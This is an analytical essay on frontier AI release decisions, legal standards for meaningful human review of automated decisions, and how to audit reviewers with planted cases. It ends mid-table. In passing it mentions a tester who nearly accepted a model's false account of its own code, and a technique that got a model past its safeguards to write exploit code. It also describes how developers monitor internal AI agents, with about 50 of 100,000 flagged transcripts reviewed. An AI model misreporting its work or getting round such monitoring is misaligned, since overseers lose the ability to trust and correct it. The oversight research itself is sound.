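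Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The results mostly support that, though less strongly than the launch announcement suggests. In the announcement, Anthropic cited more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing without a universal jailbreak. According to the system card, the testing effort of about that size targeted Opus 4.8, and participants couldn't automate their attacks or go back a step after being blocked. AISI had made the most progress and was still testing when Anthropic launched the model.

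AISI reported what it had found so far and did not approve the release. Anthropic judged for itself that the safeguards were "robust enough".

The decision on biology was closer, and the policy did set a threshold for it. In one exercise, small teams used Mythos 5 to plan a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams with a specialist in plant disease, and graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. But the model rarely had original ideas and carried out plans even after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

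Anthropic had adopted its definition of this threshold two weeks earlier, on May 26. Under the April definition, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert teams with moderate resources, to make and use weapons far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic wrote at the time that a very literal reading already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, and that it would probably revise the wording. Under the new definition, a model must be able to replace one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers. This is very close to the April wording, so the model would have crossed the old threshold if the definition were read literally.

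The new wording affected users less than this suggests. For a model over the threshold, Anthropic currently plans to apply its existing protections to a wider range of uses. It did much the same for Fable 5 by sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

### The government's order of June 12

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, wherever they were. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes the order as the first known US use of export controls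 of this kind.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter did not specify the security concern. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the order did very little to protect the public. However, Anthropic ran these tests after being harmed by the order, and the letter gave no reasoning to compare them with.

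On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but left Fable 5 restricted, Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and users got it back on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change.

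By then, Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so the order made the product more restrictive for every user. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models that make major advances in areas relevant to national security.

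Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be transparent and set out in law. That is reasonable, because nobody could have predicted from published criteria that the Amazon report would lead to Fable 5 being taken offline.

### Two precautions in 2025

Anthropic had faced a similar doubt in May 2025, about a danger that its policy did cover. The policy then required it to make a case that each model was safely below the thresholds, and it could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. Its staff still had to judge how much doubt was enough to require stronger protections. Anthropic released the model with these protections, called ASL-3, which included better security against theft and classifiers to block help with weapons.

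Eight days before that release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came less from theft than from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. This is plausible, but the company relaxed the standard just before having to meet it.

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, requires strong safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in biology. The test for "High" was whether a model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as if it could.

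Under the framework, which OpenAI had revised that April, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The group can't stop a release on its own, and even its unanimous recommendation to treat a model as "High" needs the leadership's consent. Anthropic's officer has more formal power, because the company's policy gives the officer a share in the final decision.

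### Firm thresholds or expert judgment

The argument for firm thresholds is that a company with a finished product and competitors close behind can nearly always find a reason to release it, so it should commit to thresholds before it knows the consequences of a delay. Anthropic's handling of Opus 4 is good evidence for this, because the company had agreed in advance to treat doubt as a reason for stronger protections and did so when the doubt arose.

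Mythos Preview is the best evidence that release decisions should involve human judgment. The people who wrote the thresholds had not included hacking, which turned out to be the most urgent danger, so a company that did only what its policy required could have released the model. Fixed tests also stop being useful over time, as Anthropic's did with Opus 4.6.

A threshold also binds a company only until the company changes it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer, who apply the thresholds, also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and it changed the definition of its weapons threshold two weeks before making its closest decision yet on that threshold. It had announced the change in April and had a good reason for it. Even so, a rule that the company can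 rewrite that quickly provides much less protection than the word "threshold" suggests.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also warns that other companies may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. The point about honesty is convincing for a promise that Anthropic was certain to break, but less convincing for one that would have been difficult but possible to keep.

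When experts go further than the rules require, as Anthropic did in April, the worst result is usually a delayed product, but people can be hurt when experts do less than a rule would have required. Without a rule, outsiders also have nothing to compare the decision with. The safest arrangement is a fixed minimum that experts can exceed but not lower, and Anthropic's policy was closer to this before February than it is now. Anthropic objects that stopping alone would give the lead to less careful developers. This objection is serious if such developers are close behind, but Anthropic also judges for itself whether they are.

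Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met its new policy's threshold for automated AI research, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to pause, since the policy also requires evidence about its competitors. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. A developer that does so voluntarily can later reverse its decision.

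### What the law makes companies record

Two sets of rules now require the largest developers to document decisions like these. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework describing their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their internal governance, and how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They may redact sensitive information but must keep the full text for five years. A developer can meet these requirements without naming who approved a release or disclosing any objections to it.

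The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to report more about the decision itself. The Code is voluntary, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each of their most capable models, signers must give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must also describe how the company decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. For Fable 5, it should therefore explain how Anthropic interpreted AISI's unfinished tests. The AI Office would read that explanation, but the public is entitled to a summary at most.

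## When a human signs off: court rulings and experiments

The rules for AI developers in California and the EU require records of how a company reached a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented.

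A company that can name an employee who approved the outcome will argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. The courts then have to decide whether that employee contributed enough to exempt the decision. Removing one post would rarely affect anyone seriously enough for the article to apply, but closing an account that somebody needs for work can.

### The Uber drivers' case

Uber told four drivers that it had permanently closed their accounts for fraud, but only the message to the third driver described the behavior in question. *Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports Uber's explanation that software applied dozens of rules to find signs of fraud, and two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's information.

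In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court found "meaningful human intervention" in Uber's decisions to close accounts, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The court relied on Uber's explanation that two employees had to agree before the company closed an account.

Uber said that its staff in Krakow had investigated every case by hand, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's summary of the judgment (*April 2023*). Uber gave no example of a driver whom the team had contacted after a first warning and a temporary block, and no figures on how often such a conversation had settled a case. It also failed to explain how its reviewers had influenced the decisions on the first, second and fourth drivers. The court concluded that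 Uber had closed those three accounts solely by automated processing.

The third driver lost this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account. The interview could have given the team facts that the software lacked, and Uber could cite it in court, but it doesn't prove that the interviewer was free to keep the account open.

Uber lost because it had to show what its reviewers in Krakow contributed and could not. They may still have cleared many drivers whom the software had flagged, and figures showing this would have been strong evidence for the company.

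Uber had also refused to explain the logic of its decisions, arguing that fraudsters and competitors could exploit the information. The court held that trade secrets did not justify a complete refusal.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over decisions in which it found no human involvement. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French authority that cooperated on the case, lists temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber plans to appeal. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a person reviewed any permanent closure for fraud, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. By Uber's count, 126 drivers in Europe lost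 their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

Uber argues in its defense, in part, that a person became involved at the second step. The authority treated the suspension as a decision in its own right, because a suspended driver stops earning immediately. Pinterest's reviewers are in the same position, because the company closes accounts first and hears appeals afterwards.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

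SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

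The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It divided the GDPR's Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. It relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The court held that when a score plays such a "determining role", calculating it is itself a decision under Article 22.

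The court was worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have decided nothing. The bank couldn't provide one either, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. By the same reasoning, if one company supplies a classifier to another, the classifier's score might count as the decision if the customer closes nearly every account that scores badly.

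As with the Dutch grant officials, frequent agreement with the scores doesn't prove that the loan officers deferred to them, since the scores may have been accurate. To find out, a court would need to know what the officers did with low-scoring applications or what they would have decided without seeing the scores.

### What regulators expect of a reviewer

In the UK, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision made since February 5, 2026 counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and it lets ministers specify kinds of cases that do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. The intelligence services have a much easier test, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives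 no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. Under that test, Uber's decisions would not have counted as entirely automated even if its two reviewers had never disagreed with the software.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, considers human involvement meaningful only if a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it" (*Meaningful human involvement*). The ICO studied automated recruitment with the help of more than 30 employers, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). Most employers thought their tools only supported hiring managers, but the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement.

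In one of the ICO's examples, software marks job applicants red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can open everyone's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice reads the green applicants' answers, may look at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting those applicants. The ICO classes the red applicants' rejections as solely automated, although the manager clicked the button. The same process can therefore produce a human decision for the applicant who gets the job and an automated one for an applicant who is rejected. The German finding about SCHUFA also concerned low scores.

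Neither court gave a checklist, but their rulings and the regulators' guidance support five criteria.

| What a reviewer needs | How a process can fail | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to differ | Staff must confirm every flag | ICO's test, EU AI Act |
| Competence | The reviewer doesn't know where the software tends to err | ICO's test, EU AI Act |
| Time | The volume of cases allows only a glance at each | ICO's findings on recruitment |
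| All relevant information | The reviewer sees a color or score without the material behind it | ICO's examples |
| A record of disagreement | The company can't show a case in which a reviewer changed the result | Evidence missing in the Uber case |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, whether or not a particular decision is solely automated. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much) and disregard or reverse its output. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into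 regulated products. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and parts of law enforcement, but not ordinary content moderation or a developer's decision to release a model.

The British regulator, the ICO, does not count designing a system as being involved in the system's decisions. Under its draft guidance of March 2026, software that only applies a rule a person has already set, such as declining certain types of payment card, makes no decision. The ICO reasons that designers cannot alter a specific outcome because they finish their work before any real case exists. That makes sense for an applicant who wants someone to consider her own circumstances. But these tests mainly cover the last two of the six kinds of decision point in the parking example, the single case and the appeal, and barely cover the setting of a cut-off.

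### Three depths of human involvement

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use a tool from computability theory to distinguish between human-in-the-loop designs. They treat the software as a machine that can pause and ask a person questions it can't answer itself. They call a question a "real query" if different answers would lead to different sets of possible outputs, so a question whose answer the software doesn't use is not a real query.

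| Depth | Real queries | Example: planning a car journey |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only let the machine finish or stop it | The software proposes one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end, and the answer is the output | The driver picks one of several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, perhaps without a fixed limit | Driver and software work out times, stops and routes together |

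Let *x* be the case and *f* the person's way of answering. In trivial monitoring, the output is some *g*(*x*) that doesn't depend on *f*, unless the person stops the process. In an endpoint action, the machine turns the case into a question *q*(*x*), and the output is *f*(*q*(*x*)). In an involved interaction, the machine uses each answer to compose the next question.

Chiodo and colleagues point out that the mathematics doesn't account for human limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions in a fixed order are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options, but a driver who can answer twenty questions can't read through a million routes.

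Chiodo and colleagues use the scheme to explain the SCHUFA case. The bank formally had an endpoint action, because its staff could have lent to someone with a low score. In practice, the staff followed the score so closely that they were only monitoring it. Chiodo and colleagues recommend more involved designs, partly because each query from the machine gives the person some idea of what it is doing. But after a long exchange, nobody can easily tell whose contribution caused a bad result. They consider this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable.

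The word "trivial" is misleading where safety depends on someone's power to stop an action. A reviewer who can only approve or reject a proposed removal is a trivial monitor in this scheme, even though a rejection keeps the post online. An executive who can only block a model's release would also be one. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping a machine can be crucial to safety. Like the legal tests, their scheme also leaves out human input during training and development.

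Their main example of failure is a fatal crash in 2018 involving a self-driving Uber car. The software detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but did not warn the employee at the wheel until 0.2 seconds before it, about as long as a person takes to react. The employee was allegedly watching a phone. The employee, not the company, was held criminally liable, although the design had left almost no time to act on the warning.

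### Experiments on deference

Even a reviewer with time and authority may simply adopt the software's answer. A controlled experiment can measure this by including a group that never sees that answer, which shows how often people would have reached it on their own.

In a field experiment by Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School, Léonard Boussioux and colleagues, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations and made 3,002 decisions (*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, 2025). One group worked alone, another saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third also saw a written explanation. Evaluators who saw the AI's recommendations were 19% more likely to agree with them than those who worked alone. Boussioux says in Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?* that the effect was especially strong when the AI recommended rejection.

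The explanations made people follow the AI more, mainly when the text was persuasive and consistent across the criteria. Both groups with AI still made better decisions than the group without it, so some of this deference was justified. But the explanations may have led to worse decisions than recommendations alone. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the explanations persuaded evaluators to turn down promising innovations that an expert panel had favored. A model can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, which makes its errors hard to spot. The tester who nearly accepted Claude Fable 5.2's false account of its own code had the same difficulty.

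Deference can also make decisions less fair. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), participants read the files of criminal defendants awaiting trial, with or without a software risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), participants anchored on the score, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. The same work cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer, so professional training did not fully protect them from the AI's errors.

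Some overseers do the opposite and redo the whole task. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests, and most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results. Grading first protects them from anchoring on the AI's grades, but redoing every test saves no labor and would be impossible with millions of posts. The participants then suggested focusing on tests where they expected the AI to do badly, such as those with unusual answers or with zero or full marks, and on tests where awarding too few points would make a student fail.

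People can improve on a system's recommendations when they have information it lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made the software display wrong risk scores for some calls. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Staff had information from the call itself, so they could notice that a score didn't fit the family.

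When the decision is yes or no, such corrections improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, 900 of them correct, and a reviewer reverses 60. If 40 of the reversals correct an error and 20 introduce one, accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. If those two numbers are swapped, accuracy falls to 88%. Improving on the software gets harder as the software gets better, because there are fewer errors to find.

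*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Compared with that better performer, the combination tended to do better on tasks where people outperformed the AI and worse where the AI outperformed people. Most of these experiments used systems weaker than today's, so adding a reviewer to a current model may reduce accuracy in more tasks than it did then. A company may still accept a few more routine mistakes if the reviewer reliably stops the rare disastrous one.

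### Whether oversight rules legitimize flawed systems

Ben Green, one of the researchers behind the pretrial experiment, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, since they follow bad advice and override good advice. Permitting an algorithm on condition that someone oversees it therefore lets an agency adopt a flawed system while appearing to protect the public. When the system fails, the blame falls on the employee who was supposed to catch the error. Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

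British law shows how such a rule can backfire. Someone who receives a significant, solely automated decision is entitled to information about it, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest it. An employer that adds meaningful human involvement no longer owes the applicant these safeguards. If the reviewer turns out to be less independent than the employer believed, the applicant has had neither a real review nor these safeguards. The 2021 Uber ruling also supports Green, because the court approved a review process based on the company's own description of it.

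One reply is that oversight works under the right conditions. Chiodo and colleagues cite Sterz and others (2024), who say an overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene and share the aims of the oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for making oversight effective. The example of the hotline staff in Allegheny County suggests that such conditions can exist outside a laboratory. Green could accept all this and still ask an agency to prove that its own reviewers meet the conditions before relying on their oversight.

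Courts can recognize token human reviews, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did, but this protection is slow. The drivers had to sue, lose and appeal, and most people who lose an account won't sue.

A person in the process can also have value that accuracy scores don't measure. Someone who interviews a driver can hear an explanation, give reasons and take responsibility for the result. Many drivers would reasonably want an interview even if interviews didn't reduce the number of wrong closures.

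Green's argument is convincing against rules that require only that a person be present, but weaker against rules that require evidence of what the person contributed. It also applies to companies, although they don't need public approval for their software. Before telling users that a person checks its decisions, a company could plant some wrong recommendations among its reviewers' normal cases and count how many the reviewers catch.

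## How to audit where decisions are made

An audit of the whole process should show how much each human choice affects the outcomes. Planting wrong recommendations among reviewers' normal cases tests only one step. The auditor first collects every public description of the process, lists the decision points, and finds out who can change each one. An auditor who starts with the logs will see only the steps the company chose to log. The auditor then obtains logs and change histories, tests how much each choice changes the outcomes, and compares the results with the public descriptions.

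In an invented example, a social network's classifier scores 1,000,000 posts in a month for possible threats. Software removes the 20,000 posts that score above 0.9. Another 10,000 posts, which score between 0.7 and 0.9, go to reviewers with a recommendation to remove them. The reviewers overrule the recommendation in 500 cases (5%) and remove the other 9,500 posts. The remaining 970,000 stay up without review.

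### Collecting descriptions and listing decision points

The network promises on its help page that trained moderators make the final decision on threatening posts, but its transparency report mentions human review only for "borderline" posts. It also advertises for moderators who can handle 300 posts an hour, or one every 12 seconds. The auditor saves dated copies of all three documents, because the company may edit them once it knows about the audit. Contradictions between them suggest where to look, as they did when Trujillo and colleagues compared platforms' two sets of EU records.

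The auditor lists the decision points by following several posts from upload to outcome and asking at each step what could have gone differently. At least one post should be one that nobody flagged. Otherwise the auditor may overlook the lower cut-off, which keeps 970,000 posts away from the reviewers.

| Decision point | In the example | Who can change it | What to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Ban on credible threats | Policy team | Earlier versions and reasons for changes |
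| Labels | 40,000 sample posts | A contractor's annotators | Each annotator's vote as well as the majority label |
| Automatic removal | Scores above 0.9 | Engineering manager | Change history |
| Start of human review | Scores above 0.7 | Operations manager | Change history and review budget |
| Single case | Remove or leave up | Reviewer | What the screen showed, the decision and the time taken |
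| Appeal | Restore or not | Second reviewer | The outcome and any later change to the rule |

### Finding out who can change each setting

An organization chart may name the wrong person, so the auditor should ask who has permission to edit a setting in the software and who approved its last few changes. At the invented network, the policy team officially owns the lower cut-off, but the operations manager has made every change to it and therefore decides which possible threats anyone reads. The manager also has a financial reason to keep the cut-off high, because the reviewers are paid from the manager's budget and starting review at 0.6 would raise their workload from 10,000 posts a month to 25,000.

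Interviews can uncover powers that leave no trace in the software. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders decided against calling the police in the Tumbler Ridge case, but OpenAI's public account of how it handled threats did not mention that they had this power. Reviewers can also say what happens to them when they disagree with the software. If the company counts each disagreement as the reviewer's error until a supervisor confirms the reviewer was right, reviewers have less authority than the manual gives them.

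### Obtaining logs and change histories

For each post, the auditor needs the score, the classifier version, the cut-offs in force that day, and what the reviewer saw and did. The auditor also needs a random sample of the posts that stayed up, because records of removals, like those in the EU database, can't show what the software missed.

An auditor may find decisions in the change history that nobody announced. Until March, the network's cut-off for human review was 0.6. The operations manager then raised it to 0.7 to clear a backlog. The published rule stayed the same, but removals fell by 23%, from 38,500 a month to 29,500. If engineers also retrained the classifier in March, an auditor can't tell from the history alone which change caused the drop.

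### Testing how far each choice moves outcomes

The auditor can separate the two causes by rerunning the same month's posts with only the cut-off changed, without letting the results affect users. Lowering the cut-off to 0.6 would send 15,000 more posts to review, and the reviewers would remove 9,000 of them. This one setting would therefore change 9,000 outcomes, while the reviewers changed 500 by departing from the software's recommendation.

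For this test, the reviewers can read a random sample of 400 of the 15,000 posts. If they would remove 240 of those, the estimated removal rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. That is between 8,300 and 9,700 removals across all the posts.

The comparison between 9,000 and 500 has limits. A big enough change to any setting will alter many outcomes, so the auditor has to choose an alternative that a reasonable person might have chosen. A setting of 0.6 is a fair choice because the network used it until March. The 9,000 removals also depend on the reviewers, who would have to judge each post. The 500 counts only how often these reviewers disagreed with the software, and other reviewers might have decided differently. If a second team judged 1,000 of the same posts and reached a different result in 80, replacing the reviewers would change about 800 outcomes in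 the month, which is still far fewer than 9,000.

Counting outcomes also gives every post the same weight. A credible threat against a school matters more than hundreds of insults, so the auditor should report serious cases separately.

The choice of which cases people see can matter even more when software produces most of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organization Apollo Research, examines how AI developers monitor the AI agents they use internally. According to Anthropic figures cited in the report, the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50 after software has filtered and summarized them. Even if the reviewers judged all 50 perfectly, the people who designed the filter would still have determined which 50 they saw.

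### What a 5% override rate can mean

The network's 5% override rate doesn't show that its software is accurate, because reviewers may miss mistakes. The rate would be 5% if the software wrongly recommended removing 500 of the 10,000 posts and the reviewers caught every mistake. It would also be 5% if the software was wrong about 2,000 posts and the reviewers caught only a quarter of them.

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers overrule, and *f* the share of correct ones that they overrule by mistake. The override rate is then

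*r* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The company's logs give only *r*, so the auditor can't work out the other three without more evidence.

The override rate also depends on the cut-off. If the cut-off were lowered to 0.6, reviewers would see 15,000 more posts and leave up 6,000 of them, or 40%, because lower-scoring posts are less likely to be threats. The overall override rate would rise from 5% to 26%, even though the reviewers would be no more independent.

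*EduPanel* (2026) found that how often experts revise their own ratings can reveal little about how often they notice an AI's errors. In the study, an AI system rated teaching videos, and researchers planted errors among its ratings. Experts changed 17% of their own ratings when the AI was correct and 21% when it was wrong, but they disagreed with 10% of the correct AI ratings and 44% of the planted errors. They often recognized a bad rating without revising their own.

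### Using planted cases

To measure *c*, the auditor plants 200 harmless posts in the reviewers' queue, each with a recommendation to remove it. Several experts have agreed beforehand that the posts are harmless, and the software prevents any removal from taking effect. If the reviewers overrule 60 of the 200 recommendations, the catch rate is 30%. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.06,

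or about 6 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 24% and 36%. The margin assumes that the cases are independent. It would be wider if a few careless reviewers handled most of them. Halving it would take four times as many planted cases.

The auditor also plants 200 real threats with a correct recommendation. Otherwise a reviewer who overruled 30% of recommendations at random would appear to catch 30% of errors. Suppose the reviewers wrongly overrule four of these, so that *f* is 2%. Rearranging the earlier equation gives

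*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*) = (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.30 − 0.02) ≈ 0.107.

The software was therefore wrong about roughly 1,070 of the 10,000 posts. The reviewers kept up about 320 of these harmless posts and let the network remove the other 750. They also left up about 180 real threats. If the auditor had ignored *f*, the estimate would have been about 1,670 wrong recommendations, over 50% higher.

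A low catch rate doesn't show why reviewers miss errors. To find out why, the auditor can give similar posts to other reviewers who don't see the score or the recommendation. If they correctly leave up 70% of the harmless posts, seeing the score and recommendation is probably making the first group defer. If they also leave up only 30%, the rule may be unclear or the reviewers may lack context, and hiding the score would not help.

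These estimates depend on which cases are planted. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of errors two points from the right rating and 55% of those four points off. An auditor who plants only obvious mistakes will make reviewers look more careful than they are. Whoever selects the cases therefore also has discretion, and should publish how they chose them.

A moderation audit should include posts whose meaning depends on something missing from the screen, such as the joke the user was replying to, because AI systems can miss omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. In the seven cases that none of them found, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak doesn't know how well the planted errors match those in real papers,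 and the estimate of 1,070 has the same uncertainty.

Airports have used planted cases for years. Many countries require systems that add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage, to train security staff and identify those who miss too many. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some of these pictures look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. Moderators might likewise recognize a test post if its account has no friends or history.

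Planted cases can also change the behavior they are meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search displays for a letter that appeared in only 10% of them. The students found the letter more often when researchers added displays that contained it and showed them afterwards where it was. Further experiments suggested that people search better because the target seems more common, and that the benefit is mostly limited to targets that resemble the planted ones.

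For half of the students, adding 50 planted displays to 250 real ones raised the share containing the letter from 10% to 25%. The 400 planted posts at the network would raise the share of wrong recommendations only from about 11% to 12%, so they should affect the result much less. Any effect would probably make the reviewers look better than usual. For this reason, a company that wants better reviewing could keep planting cases after the audit.

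### Time per decision

The time a reviewer spends on a decision can show that no proper review took place. Nobody can watch a three-minute video in 12 seconds, so a decision made that quickly relied on something else, perhaps the score. Some fast decisions are sound, however, because an experienced reviewer can recognize an obvious threat in three seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence that a review did take place, since the reviewer may have opened the post and then answered the telephone. Setting a minimum time may only teach staff to wait before clicking.

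Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring human review at AI developers by how long reviewers take and how many planted flaws they catch. The two measures are most useful together. If the network's reviewers catch 20% of planted flaws when they spend under ten seconds on a review and 60% when they spend a minute, workload is a likely cause of the misses. To confirm this, the auditor would have to randomly assign reviewers different workloads, because those who take longer may just be more careful.

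How much an AI reviewer checks can strongly affect how many errors it catches. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked drafts in which researchers had planted wrong financial figures. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of a company's accounts and all of them when it could look up nine. The experiment did not test human reviewers, and it used errors that a look-up could settle, while many disputed posts cannot be settled that way.

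In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, students found the letter more often in sessions with added practice or planted displays than in ordinary sessions. They also took longer to decide that it was absent, about 3.0 seconds compared with 2.8, but the extra time doesn't seem to explain the improvement. When the researchers tracked eye movements in a later experiment, planted displays led people to look at the right items without increasing the number they inspected.

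### Measuring the discretion that principles leave

Planted cases need a right answer, but annotators often judge cases where the rules don't determine one. Buyl and colleagues measure the resulting freedom to decide, or alignment discretion, in data where an annotator chooses the better of two chatbot replies. For each written principle *c*, let *p*꜀ be 1 if the principle favors the first reply, −1 if it favors the second and 0 if it favors neither. Based on these values, every pair of replies falls into one of three groups.

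| Group | Condition | What the annotator can do |
|---|---|---|
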